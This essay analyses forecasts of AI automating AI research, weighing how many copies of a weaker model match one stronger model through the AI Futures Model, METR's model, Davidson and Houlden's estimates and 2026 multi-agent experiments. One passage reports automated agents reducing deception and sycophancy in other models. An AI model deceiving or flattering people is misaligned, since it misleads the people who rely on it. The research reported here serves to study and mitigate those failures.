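Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the AI Futures Model after talking to its creators and raised several doubts about how it handles taste, including one about its use of an average. If the top 0.3% of researchers each have a taste of 3.7, they contribute only about 1% of the company's total taste. Kwa thinks they matter far more than this because they set the direction for everyone else.

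If Kwa is right, the company's effective taste is much closer to 3.7 than to 1.09. An AI with median taste would then add almost nothing, and even one as good as the best researcher would add much less than the 3.4-fold gain calculated above. Most of the benefit would have to come from AI with better taste than the best human. The AI Futures Project had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. Lifland replied that a faithful version would be complicated because it would have to give each human and AI a separate budget of experiment compute. The current model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other.

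Kwa's second doubt is about extrapolation. At 9 SDs above the human median, the formula makes an AI's ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and Kwa has "no idea" whether that is true. This level matters to the forecast because the AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the company's best human is twice that human's lead over the median. In a company of 1,000 researchers, that is about 9 SDs. Lifland answers that the model's limit on taste makes growth slower than exponential at high levels, and that the survey of 12 supports the exponential form within the human range. The survey provides no evidence beyond that range, so the 50-fold figure remains a guess.

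The third objection is that the model uses one parallel penalty for humans and AI. Kwa suggests that superhuman researchers could coordinate better and might find ways to run experiments with less compute. The estimates behind the equation came from a different situation, in which human researchers had ten times the compute or unlimited labour. Lifland agreed that AI should ideally have its own penalty. In the example above, a thousand times as much coding labour would make research 4.1 times as fast with a λ of 0.7, compared with 2.9 times as fast with a λ of 0.5. The higher λ would make headcount somewhat more valuable, but it would not change the ceiling.

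A commenter on Kwa's summary questioned whether taste is a general ability. On this view, researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that taste loses value as the field moves on to new problems. An AI could improve its taste a lot by reading every paper and interview, but it would then need new experimental results to keep that taste current. This would undermine the model's separation of taste from experiments, because a company that ran too few experiments would also stop improving its taste. The problem is less serious if taste transfers well to new problems.

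### A model without taste

Kwa went on to build METR's simpler model, which doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Kwa regards its early stages as part of the planning that coding already involves, and leaves out superhuman taste. The two equations are

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{50}/CS\right)^{v}}.$$

Here $L$ is human labour only, $C$ is compute, $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which it can do half of them. The exponent $v$ sets how quickly $f$ rises with effective compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour, so the company benefits as if it had ten times the staff.

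The number of AI copies doesn't appear in the first equation. Kwa assumes that AI does its share fast enough that it never delays the work, so doubling the copies would add nothing. A better model still helps because it can take over more tasks, so the exchange rate between quality and headcount is infinite. This follows from assuming that humans remain the bottleneck, so it isn't evidence about a company whose AI can do everything.

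The same assumptions keep progress from accelerating on fixed inputs. Once AI does most of the work, doubling software multiplies effective labour by $2^v$ and the pace of progress by $2^{v\alpha}$, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Progress would accelerate only if $v\alpha$ exceeded β. In METR's ranges, $v\alpha$ is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this condition is never met. The AI Futures Model's median for taste alone is 0.248, and its values vary enough to exceed β in 38% of simulations.

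Even so, the simpler model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by around 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Little of this increase comes directly from labour. At the middle of METR's ranges, 99% automation is equivalent to multiplying the human staff by a hundred, but it less than triples the pace of research. Fast growth in compute accounts for much of the rest of the increase.

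Kwa and Lifland also disagree about whether there is a ceiling on the progress that more labour or more compute alone can produce. Kwa uses a Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling, and asked why the AI Futures Model doesn't do the same, since its estimate of ρ is so close to zero. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then give unlimited progress with the same staff, which seems implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and argues that it hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that Kwa's simpler model covers. Lifland accepts this for Kwa's model, where people always do part of the work. But once AI can do all of the coding, the ratio can change much more, and the ceiling determines how much a larger workforce can add to progress.

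Kwa therefore uses the simpler model to predict when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be afterwards. Kwa writes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.

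## Evidence on whether many weaker models match fewer stronger ones

Most of the exchange rates above come from surveys, comparisons between human researchers, and guesses. A more direct test is to give many copies of a weaker model and a few copies of a stronger one the same task and the same budget. Several groups ran roughly this test in 2026, mostly on tasks that a program can score.

### Repeated attempts

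The simplest way to use extra copies is to let each one attempt the task alone and keep the best result. If an attempt either succeeds or fails, the *coverage* of $N$ attempts is the chance that at least one succeeds. When every attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$,

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-s)^N.$$

Suppose a frontier model solves a problem 80% of the time and a cheaper model 10% of the time. With 16 attempts, the cheaper model is slightly more likely to solve it than the frontier model is with one. If the cheaper model succeeds only 1% of the time, it needs about 160 attempts to match the frontier model's single attempt.

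An average success rate can hide problems that the cheaper model never solves. If its 10% comes from a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its coverage can't exceed 50%, so no number of copies would match the frontier model's 80%.

Coverage also helps only if the company can tell which attempt succeeded. Choosing one of the 16 attempts at random still works only 10% of the time. A proof checker or a set of tests can pick out a correct one. Without either, the company can take the most common answer, but this works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

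*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 that measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts and observed a tradeoff between the quality and quantity of attempts at equal compute. Newer work suggests that small models gain less from repetition than the formula implies.

One reason is that weaker models are poor at choosing between their own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that no other method beat repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens, including having a model revise its answer. It also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers. Below 7 billion parameters, taking the most common answer worked better than asking the model to pick the best one. At 7 billion, the two methods did equally well.

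Small models also run out of new ideas. In *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026), GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions proposed chemical compositions for stable crystals. After about 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, the mini version had produced more repeats than promising new compositions, and the nano version reached that point slightly earlier. The full-sized model did significantly better, which the paper attributes to its handling of long contexts. The coverage formula assumes independent attempts, so it can greatly overstate how much a small model would find in thousands of attempts.

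### What a better average is worth

Research attempts usually get a score instead of simply passing or failing. Wang and colleagues model the scores of one model's attempts as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $N$ attempts is then

$$\mu + \sigma a_N,$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It rises slowly, from 1.5 for 10 attempts to 2.5 for 100. Solving for $N$ gives the number of attempts that a weaker model needs to match one attempt by a stronger model.

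| Stronger model's lead, in SDs of the weaker model's scores | Weaker model's attempts that match one by the stronger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 450 |
| 4 | 19,000 |

Each further standard deviation multiplies the number of attempts required by a larger factor than the last. In Davidson's illustration, every standard deviation of researcher productivity triples the equivalent headcount. Davidson's standard deviation describes differences between people, whereas the first describes a single model's luck. But if extra copies help only by making independent attempts, a constant factor undervalues large gaps in quality.

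A company would normally run the stronger model more than once too. If each of its attempts costs ten times as much and its scores vary as much as the weaker model's, Wang and colleagues calculate that it needs a lead of 1.3 standard deviations to win when the budget covers 20 attempts by the weaker model, 0.97 when it covers 100, and 0.73 when it covers 1,000. Larger budgets therefore favour quality. But if the stronger model gets nearly the same score every time, repeating it adds almost nothing, and larger budgets favour quantity. It then needs a lead of 2.5 standard deviations against 100 attempts by the weaker model and 3.2 against 1,000.

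### Teams of small agents against a frontier model

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on 12 tasks, including speeding up code for AI chips, training a classifier and writing proofs that a computer can check. They mainly used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent worked for 12 hours, except on one task. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten whose members could post results to a shared forum. The table shows five of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and the columns for several agents or teams show the expected best score.

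| Task | One agent | 10 agents alone | One team of 10 | 100 agents alone | Ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 52 | 69 | 79 | 82 | 95 |
| Balancing load in a mixture-of-experts model | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Choosing which training data to label | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Speeding up a vision model | 3.6× | 5.7× | 6.7× | 6.3× | 8.3× |
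| Formalising Carleson's theorem | 3.5 | 12 | 23 | 19 | 55 |

Adding more lone agents soon stopped helping much. On every task, 20 lone agents achieved at least 60% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. With 100 agents, the teams beat the lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Teamwork helped most on the Carleson formalisation, where individual agents rarely got far but could build on one another's progress.

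The same study compared the small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, at equal dollar cost. A Qwen team of ten cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Qwen teams that cost the same as five frontier agents beat them on four of the eight tasks with enough frontier runs.

On the Carleson task, the budget for five frontier agents paid for eight Qwen teams, or 16 Qwen agents for each frontier agent. The best score was 52 among the teams and 48 among the frontier agents. However, a single frontier agent beat an average Qwen team, which in turn beat the best of 100 Qwen agents working alone. On this task, matching one frontier agent therefore took more than 100 Qwen agents working alone but fewer than 16 working in teams.

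This comparison favours the small model in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by the cost of its chips but GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's token prices, which include a profit margin. A company running its own frontier model could afford more copies than they assumed. Second, the frontier agents worked alone, so only the small model benefited from teamwork, though a frontier model might benefit less. With the stronger open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams beat lone agents at every budget on only three of eight tasks, partly because a single agent already did well on the easier ones.

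Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a case where the stronger model scored higher. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications, working either as single agents or as a lead agent with up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of automated tests that the finished applications passed.

| Setup | Score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort, one agent | 77.6% | $1.22 |
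| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort, team | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort, one agent | 91.5% | $4.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort, one agent | 89.0% | $4.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort, team | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort, team | 91.2% | $9.10 |

A single Opus agent did about as well as the best Sol team for less than half the price. Of the four comparisons between a team and a single agent using the same model and effort level, only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup once, and the task it tested, building applications, is more routine than research.

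The teams here also divided a single job, while Wang and colleagues kept the best result from several teams. Dividing a job adds expense because every subagent has to keep rereading the specification and its own working notes. A copy in a team can therefore cost more than a copy working alone, and a headcount based on the price of lone copies would be too high.

### Where extra agents stop helping

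On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues put all the agents in one large team, the team's score fell when it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The evidence for the largest teams is thin because they ran each size only once or twice per task. The agents' forum also listed only the newest and unread posts, so better software might have helped.

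Copying probably explains part of the decline. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly, but a large team then explores fewer alternatives. Appointing a manager didn't solve the problem. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could communicate only through it, teams did worse than lone agents on all three reported tasks.

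Training can make a model better at teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Organisations beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. Two models without this training did worse on 12 of the 16 when they used the same setup. The parallel penalty λ therefore depends partly on the model, and a company might reduce the coordination losses from running more copies without improving how well each copy works alone.

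Much of the organisations' advantage came from using more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think for as many tokens as the whole organisation, the agent recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's main benefit was speed, since it reached a similar score in about a third of the estimated time.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a small version of the crowding test that Trammell proposed, in which four parallel agents did no better than one on a small training task called nanochat-autoresearch. Four agents did better than one on the study's other three tasks, by 21% on a programming contest problem. This suggests that adding agents may help less with improving training than with the average benchmark task, though four agents on one training task can't establish a general limit.

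*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents. With $N$ subagents working for time $t$, performance on a scale from 0 to 100 is

$$P = \frac{100\,g}{1+g}, \qquad g = k\,\log(ct+1)\,\log(bN+1),$$

where $k$, $c$ and $b$ are constants. When $bN$ is 10, doubling the number of subagents raises $g$ by 27%. When it is 1,000, doubling them raises $g$ by only 10%. This resembles Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption that λ falls as the workforce grows. However, *AIRA_2* chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so its fit is weak evidence about how fast the returns fall in much larger groups.

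In one result, extra copies beat extra speed, contrary to the usual assumption. On the graph classification task, Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. A copy that worked twice as fast would presumably reach the twelve-hour score in six hours. Two copies working separately at normal speed for six hours had an expected best score of 57.6.

The agents seem to have got stuck rather than run out of time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found that agents' progress leveled off as their sessions got longer, even when they could communicate. On one task, a team whose members periodically discarded their session history finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Extra speed might be more useful to agents that can discard their history.

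### The large research runs of 2026

The largest published test of using many agents comes from a mathematical proof rather than an AI experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

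The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages. If the whole group ran throughout and produced all of those tokens, each agent averaged about 41 tokens per second. That is close to the slow end of Dean's hardware curve, so OpenAI seems to have relied more on many copies than on very fast ones. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the output tokens would have cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a consistent figure from company executives, who put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

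The run shows that 10,000 agents can produce an important result, but it doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough, because OpenAI reports no attempt at the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes problem may have been harder, or the larger group may have wasted effort.

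Other changes during the run make it even harder to tell how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI gave the agents the Euler solution, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful findings between groups. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Any of these changes could have mattered more than adding agents.

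It is equally unclear how many copies of a weaker model would match one copy of a stronger model. OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and launched the effort partly because that model had suddenly improved. To measure the difference, the company would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same problem, starting material and budget. If 10,000 copies of Astra failed and 100,000 succeeded, one copy of the internal model would probably match between 1 and 10 copies of Astra. If Astra failed however many copies ran, the better model might have been indispensable. OpenAI did use Astra for the next step, and it took 17 hours to turn the finished proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

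Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a problem closer to AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in other models. Public benchmarks measured each failure, so the agents could test an idea and improve it.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The results on larger models suggest that companies can sometimes find methods through cheap experiments on small models and apply them to larger ones. But the agents reached 85% through repeated testing, so the figure reflects how much they searched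 as well as how good each idea was.

An earlier Anthropic project used nine copies of Claude, far fewer agents than the Navier–Stokes run. They worked in parallel on a method for training a model with imperfect supervision. Anthropic reports that after 800 cumulative hours they reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means the method does as well as training on correct answers. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

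The comparison with humans in these projects doesn't show how a weaker model would have done. Nine copies of a weaker model might have reached the same score more slowly, or never found the crucial ideas. The project cost $18,000, so a company could easily afford to repeat it with several models and group sizes. An automatic score would make the results simple to compare.

### Choosing between research proposals

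Most of these experiments had a score to guide the agents, which researchers don't have when deciding which project to start. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model predicts which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, scored 60%, and the other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. With 92 pairs, that margin is about 10 points, so Fable 5's score is also barely distinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the scores average over both orders.

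More copies would help only if their mistakes differed. If 25 copies of Fable 5 each had an independent 60% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. But copies of one model share biases. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, even when instructed not to. If every copy makes that mistake on the same pairs, voting won't correct it.

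Dividing the budget among more copies could even worsen the results. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between strengthening one agent and running more agents, each with a smaller share of a fixed budget. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, so a vote among many low-effort copies would combine guesses that are no better than chance.

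A rough calculation shows how much judgement matters when a company has many proposals. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, and a judge's ratings have a correlation of $r$ with their true quality. The judge then picks the better of two random proposals with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

and the proposal it rates highest out of $N$ is, on average, $r\,a_N$ standard deviations better than a typical one. The table treats the TASTE scores as if they measured true quality on random pairs.

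| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Gain from 10 proposals | From 100 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 0.5 SD | 0.8 SD | 1.0 SD |
| Experienced researcher | 77% | 1.2 SD | 1.9 SD | 2.4 SD |
| Perfect | 100% | 1.5 SD | 2.5 SD | 3.2 SD |

A researcher choosing from 10 proposals does better than Fable 5 choosing from 1,000. Fable 5 would need about 6,000 proposals to match the researcher, and a model that chose at random would gain nothing from having more proposals to choose from. These figures depend on the assumptions, particularly because TASTE uses pairs on which one researcher saw a clear difference.

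These results are discouraging for a company hoping to get better judgement by paying for a bigger model. A frontier model may write better proposals and carry them out more reliably, yet be little better than a cheap one at choosing between them. This is in some tension with the AI Futures Model, in which research taste improves steadily with effective compute.

TASTE is too narrow to refute that assumption, though. It scores models against the opinions of ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, not against the results of the proposed projects, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. People may agree more about experiments meant to improve a training method, where past results provide clearer guidance.

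*TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste by outcomes instead of opinions. Models propose experiments, and the benchmark compares how much compute they and human experts need to reach the same result. A model with twice the experts' taste needs half as much compute as they do. This measure suits the forecasting models far better than agreement with researchers does, because it expresses judgement in experiment compute. A forecaster would also need to know how much adding copies of a weaker model reduces the compute its experiments need to calculate an exchange rate between weaker and stronger models.

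### When checking is cheap and when it isn't

In the earlier cost calculation, cheap models did best on work that a program can check. These experiments support that, but they also show that the results depend heavily on whether the copies share their work. The Carleson result suggests that teams can be worth running at a price ratio of 16, even when copies of the same model working separately are a poor substitute at a ratio of 100.

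But an automatic check can require a lot of hardware. In one of Wang and colleagues' chip-programming tasks, a team of 100 small-model agents needed 40 Nvidia H200 chips to run the model and another 100 H100s, one per agent for the whole run, to measure the speed of the agents' code. Replacing five frontier agents with 80 small ones would therefore have required 80 testing chips instead of 5. If the test is a training run instead of a speed measurement, the extra chips come out of experiment compute, which many forecasters already expect to be the main constraint. A cheap researcher that needs many more experiments may then cost more overall than a frontier one.

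Choosing a research direction, judging whether a result is important, and deciding whether a small experiment justifies a large one are harder to check. For these tasks, extra copies of a weak model mostly produce more options for someone else to judge. The evidence so far doesn't show that a bigger model reliably makes these judgements well either. A company may therefore gain more from keeping experienced people in charge of them, or from finding small experiments that predict large ones well. Such experiments would turn some of the judgements into checkable tasks, so copies of a weak model could do more of the work.

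## How far projected speedups move with the exchange rate

The experiments so far don't establish a precise exchange rate between quality and headcount, so it matters how much each forecast depends on the assumed rate. In Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought, a modest change in the rate determines whether progress accelerates after AI takes over research.

### Whether progress accelerates

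Progress accelerates in this model if $r$ is above 1, meaning that software doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 by adjusting one historical measurement five times.

| Step | Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
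| Fine-tuning, tools and prompts improve too | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to design algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 in the second row is the exchange rate. It counts each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of copies. The last step assumes that $r$ falls steadily to zero over the ten OOMs or so that separate software from its limits, and that three of those OOMs are gone by 2030. It therefore removes 30% of $r$, whatever $r$ was before. Multiplying everything except the exchange rate gives

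$$r \approx 0.6 \times \text{doublings of copies per doubling of effective compute}.$$

Progress accelerates only if the factor is above about 1.7, the value that the toy experiments behind it also suggest. The table applies the formula to each estimate of the factor. The chance of acceleration assumes the same relative spread as Davidson and Houlden's distribution, which runs from a third of the median to three times it. The last column runs their equations at median values, with an initial software speedup of 8 and limits 11 years of progress away.

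| Basis for the factor | Factor | Median $r$ | Chance that progress accelerates | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality adds nothing beyond one doubling | 1 | 0.6 | 27% | 2 |
| Survey-based conversion | 1.1 | 0.7 | 33% | 2 |
| Toy experiments | 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% | 3 |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 1.2 | 58% | 4 |
| Human productivity studies | 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 7 |

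Only the row for a factor of 2 corresponds to the published forecast, in which the chance of acceleration is about 60%. The other rows and the whole last column are new calculations from the paper's parameters.

Across these factors, the first year brings between 2 and 7 years of progress. Varying the initial speedup across Davidson and Houlden's full range, from 2 to 32, changes the same result from about 1 year to 6.5 years. So the exchange rate matters about as much as the initial speedup, though it gets far less space in the paper.

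The paper's main estimates are about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Its range for $r$, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes every median in the table, so these estimates already allow for some error in the factor. But they are centred on a factor of 2, so a forecaster who trusted the survey-based conversion would have to lower both probabilities.

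### Can cheaper copies alone sustain acceleration?

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements that make models cheaper to run, which avoids converting capability into copies. They start again from an $r$ of 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because running costs fall more slowly than training costs. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, lower numerical precision and better caching. They conclude that $r$ is still fairly likely to be above 1.

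However, this calculation leaves out all of the main text's three downward adjustments, which together multiply $r$ by about 0.3. Applying them would lower the appendix's range to between 0.3 and 0.6, and progress would then slow after the initial jump.

Some of the adjustments may apply less to running costs. According to the paper, experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after the main training run. Dropping the adjustment for experiment compute gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8, still below 1, and also dropping the adjustment for larger clusters gives 0.7 to 1.4. Efficiency alone might therefore sustain acceleration, but only if reductions in running costs avoid two of the three problems that slow the rest of software research. Otherwise, acceleration in this model depends on quality.

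A variant that starts before full automation simulates the gradual improvement of AI up to that point, so it doesn't need the last adjustment. Its median $r$ is 1.7, so acceleration requires a factor of only about 1.2, just above the survey-based conversion. The variant gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress within one year.

### Why pessimism about headcount helps

The condition for acceleration can also be expressed through the pace of research. At Davidson and Houlden's median for $p$, the exponent on the number of copies, a factor of 1.7 means that ten times the effective compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. The same increase in compute makes research 4 times as fast under their own conversion and 2.2 times as fast under the survey-based one.

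That threshold rises with $p$. A tenfold gain needs to make research only 1.8 times as fast if $p$ is 0.15, but 10 times as fast if $p$ is 0.6. When $p$ is low, extra researchers add little, so past growth in their number explains less of past progress. Ideas must then have been getting harder to find more slowly, so a given gain from quality produces more progress.

Davidson and Houlden draw $r$ and $p$ independently, which they defend by saying that their best evidence concerns $r$. That is reasonable for the historical figure of 1.4, which is a ratio of two growth rates, but less so for the final $r$, because the exchange rate within it depends on $p$. With the survey's 2.2-fold gain, $r$ is 0.7 if $p$ is 0.3 and just above 1 if $p$ is 0.2, the value Davidson preferred in later comments. The survey is therefore compatible with acceleration, but only if extra copies contribute less than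 the paper assumes.

The initial speedup doesn't depend on the exchange rate, because ASARA's copies are defined as being as capable as the people they replace. Under a different definition, quality would matter from the start. Davidson and Houlden cite AI 2027's estimates of a 5-fold speedup from AI that matches the best human coders and a 417-fold speedup from AI that also matches the best researchers. With $p$ at 0.3, a company would need about 2.5 million times as many copies of the weaker AI to make up that difference, which is unrealistic.

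### How far a cheaper model can trail

For a company choosing between two existing models, the exchange rate determines how far the cheaper one can lag behind. Suppose it costs a tenth as much to run and has $x$ OOMs less effective compute. If each OOM multiplies the pace of research by $m$, and spending the savings on more or faster copies multiplies it by $g$, the cheaper model is the better choice when

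$$x < \frac{\log g}{\log m}.$$

With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, ten times as many copies would make research $10^{0.3}$, or 2.0, times as fast, while running the same number of copies ten times as fast would make it $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2, times as fast. The middle column of the table uses Greenblatt's assumption that a smaller model's speed rises with the cube root of its cost advantage. The company then gets 4.6 times as many copies, each running 2.2 times as fast, which makes research 2.3 times as fast.

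| Gain in pace per OOM | Savings buy copies | Savings buy both | Savings buy speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (Davidson and Houlden) | 0.5 OOM | 0.6 OOM | 0.8 OOM |
| 2.8× (without cheaper running) | 0.7 OOM | 0.8 OOM | 1.1 OOM |
| 2.2× (survey) | 0.9 OOM | 1.1 OOM | 1.5 OOM |

The second row leaves out the half-doubling from lower running costs, in case the price difference already includes it. But Davidson and Houlden assume that the company spends that saving on a bigger model, so the whole gain is in quality and the first row is the correct one.

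The 11-month lag estimated from benchmark prices equals about 0.9 OOMs of effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 1.1 OOMs at Greenblatt's fifteenfold. With a 4-fold gain per OOM, the frontier model gives faster research in every column. Its advantage is about 80% over using the cheaper model and spending the savings on more copies. With a 2.2-fold gain, that advantage shrinks to 3%, and the cheaper model gives faster research if the company spends the savings on speed instead.

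The last column is optimistic, since delays between chips prevent a model a tenth the size from running ten times as fast. The lag is also probably longer than 11 months for open-ended research. At 18 months, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, the smaller model would at best tie in every column.

In the AI Futures Model, how far the cheaper model can trail also depends on how much labour the company already has. With the illustrative ceiling of 20 on the gain from coding labour, ten times the coding labour makes research 1.5 times as fast for a company that starts with a human-sized staff, but only 1.3 times as fast for one that starts with a thousand times that labour. Since each OOM improves taste 1.8-fold, the cheaper model could trail by up to 0.7 OOMs in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Both limits would be lower if the calculation included better coding as well as better taste.

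### What moves the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has run its own sensitivity analysis. The time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope, which sets how much research taste AI gains from each increase in effective compute. Several other parameters can stretch that period beyond 6.5 years:

- the top human researcher's taste, relative to the median
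- AI's taste when it first automates coding
- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the pace of research with unlimited coding labour
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- how far AI must surpass the best researcher before it matches top experts in every field.

Most of these parameters affect the exchange rate. The taste slope and the top researcher's advantage determine how much a better AI model adds, and the two parameters about scarce compute and unlimited labour determine how much extra coders add. The forecast for the period after automated coding therefore depends largely on quality and headcount.

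The projected date when AI automates coding depends on things other than the exchange rate. METR points out that changing one parameter can move it from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete gets easier as the tasks get longer, and it has no direct connection to the value of better researchers.

The December 2025 version of the model is also close to a threshold. At the values behind its median result, taste would have to improve about 27% faster with effective compute for taste alone to make progress accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's factor would have to be about 17% lower for progress to stop accelerating in their model. The two medians are on opposite sides of the threshold, but both are close to it compared with the uncertainty about quality.

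With Eli Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project's model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's personal estimates are 30% and 60%. One reason his odds are higher is that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments per hour of work. That would make extra copies more valuable than the model assumes, so some of Lifland's adjustment is in effect a change to the exchange rate.

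### What Anthropic's acceleration can reveal

AI already speeds up research at the leading companies, so the size of that speedup could in principle show which exchange rate is right. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

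Progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the main measurement, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

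Comparing this with the forecasting models requires inferring labour from the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour it would take to double that pace. Computing power for training contributes part of AI progress, so software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

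These figures treat labour as if everyone worked faster. Greenblatt makes a similar calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and software responsible for two thirds of progress. The table shows what doubling the pace of AI progress would take in three models. The last column converts speed into headcount using each model's parallel penalty.

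| Model | Equivalent increase in everyone's speed | Equivalent increase in headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3× | 11× |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt reports it | 8× | 64× |
| Davidson and Houlden | 9× | 39× |

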